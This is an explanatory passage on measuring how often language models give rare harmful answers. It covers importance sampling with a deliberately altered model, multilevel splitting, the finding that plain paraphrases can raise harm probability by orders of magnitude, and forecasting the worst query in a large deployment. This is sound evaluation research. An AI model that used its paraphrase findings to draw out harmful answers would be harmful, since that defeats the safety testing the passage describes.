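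In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. Their method applies multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had used on images, to the numbers inside the model. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It generally did better when high and low estimates were penalized about equally, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer who is mainly worried about missing a danger may therefore prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

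Both studies cover only single tokens, inputs made of independent random tokens, and models far smaller than those in use. Angell and colleagues studied a more realistic case, estimating how often models with 1 to 14 billion parameters give harmful answers to real questions. Their importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to be harmful. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01 under the altered model and 0.00001 under the original, it counts as 0.001 of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

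Checking only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a language model would give if sampled repeatedly. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Ordinary rewording had an even larger effect on some requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19 on the worst paraphrase. If the other 24 had stayed at one in a million, the average would be 0.0076, about 8,000 times the original probability. Checking a ceiling on the average probability of a rare output therefore requires many paraphrases, because one of them can account for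 almost the whole average.

The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on a fallible judge. Angell and colleagues could check its estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues use a method that doesn't need the altered model. It generates many answers at once, pauses at intervals, and makes more copies of the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two seem likely to become harmful. The method draws 50 copies from those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is correct on average even if the method picks the wrong partial answers to copy more often, though the estimate then varies more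 from run to run. The developer can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues address a different problem: predicting the most dangerous query among many from a small sample. They estimate the probability of a harmful output for each query in the sample, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the line corresponds to

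$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-B}$$

where $A$ and $B$ come from the fit. Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability above 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.0001. Then $A$ is 31.1 and $B$ is 0.176. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 0.017, and for the worst of ten million it is 0.16. A sample of 1,000 queries might not produce a single harmful answer, yet the forecast warns that some query in a large deployment will produce one about every sixth time.

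Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst of 90,000. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all their sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, its predictions of when the worst query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

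A fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the sample. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same distribution. They never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead, so the example's figure for ten million queries goes beyond what they tested. Angell and colleagues got reliable forecasts for unseen paraphrases from their own harm estimates, but they too split one collection of queries at random.

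*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the forecasting method in training to make an agent's worst case easier to predict from a small set of tasks. It also points out a danger in importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which deliberately cause many failures during the test. A text-only model's failures can stay in a file, but an agent that can send payments or delete data could do real damage before the developer has an estimate.
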